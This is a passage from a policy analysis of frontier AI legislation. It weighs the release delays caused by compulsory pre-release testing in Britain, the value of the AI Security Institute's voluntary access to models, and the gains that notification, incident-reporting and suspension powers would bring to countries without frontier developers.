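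Compulsory testing before release is a more serious matter because it can delay the release. Suppose British evaluators needed 20 business days, the minimum the EU's Code suggests in most cases, and could start only once the model was finished. A developer could then release the model in the United States immediately and in Britain four weeks later. The delay would do real harm if British banks needed the model to find flaws in their software before criminals did. A duty to report incidents would not delay the release. Reynolds's argument therefore has some force against rules that delay a release and hardly any against rules that require information, but he used it against a frontier law in general.

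The officials' worry about the AI Security Institute is also better founded than the fear of losing products. Developers earn money by selling models in Britain, but they let the institute test models early largely out of goodwill and because the tests are useful. If a law replaced this voluntary arrangement with a minimum requirement, a developer might do only what the law required, perhaps handing over a nearly finished model a week before release. A bill could reduce this risk by keeping the institute separate from the regulator and using legal powers only against companies that refuse to cooperate.

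The developers don't sound as if they are about to leave. Burnham told MPs that people at the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had said intervention was needed (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). When Anthropic objected to the American order in June, it said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. These statements are weak evidence, because companies can support regulation in general and still oppose every specific bill. But they make it harder to argue that any law at all would drive the companies away.

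### What a country without frontier developers would gain

Most of the countries in this comparison have no frontier developer of their own. Britain is a borderline case. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and Narayan told MPs that none of the leading companies is incorporated in Britain or trains its models there.

For a country like Taiwan, the main benefit of a threshold is information. Without a law, its government learns about a new model when everyone else does, from whatever the developer publishes. If developers had to notify the government, it would know which models were coming and what testing had found, and it could warn hospitals and power companies in time. It would also have a named person to call after an incident.

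The other benefit of adopting these provisions is legal power. A government needs a legal basis to suspend a dangerous service within its borders, and an emergency is a bad time to write one. Even if the government never used the power, developers would take its questions more seriously.

Separate national evaluations could duplicate a lot of work. If ten countries each required their own 20-day evaluation involving five of the developer's engineers full-time, one release would take 1,000 working days of engineers' time instead of 100. The other nine evaluations would probably find little that the first had missed. There are also too few qualified evaluators to staff ten institutes, and a weak institute might approve a dangerous model and give people false confidence.

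The harder problem for a mid-sized country is leverage, since it can do little to a foreign developer beyond restricting sales. South Korea, with about 52 million people, shows that such a country can enact these duties, but it offers little evidence on whether one can enforce them. Its fines are very small and mostly on hold, so developers have had no reason to leave and little reason to comply.

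A small country would do best with a modest rule. It could require any developer that sells there and is subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties to send copies of its EU safety reports, report incidents that affect people in the country, and name a contact. The government wouldn't need to set a compute threshold or evaluate models itself. However, the European Commission would decide which models the law covers, which some parliaments would dislike, and developers might ask for confidentiality guarantees before handing over security details. Developers would still have little reason to withhold a model from the country, since they would already have done the paperwork for the EU.
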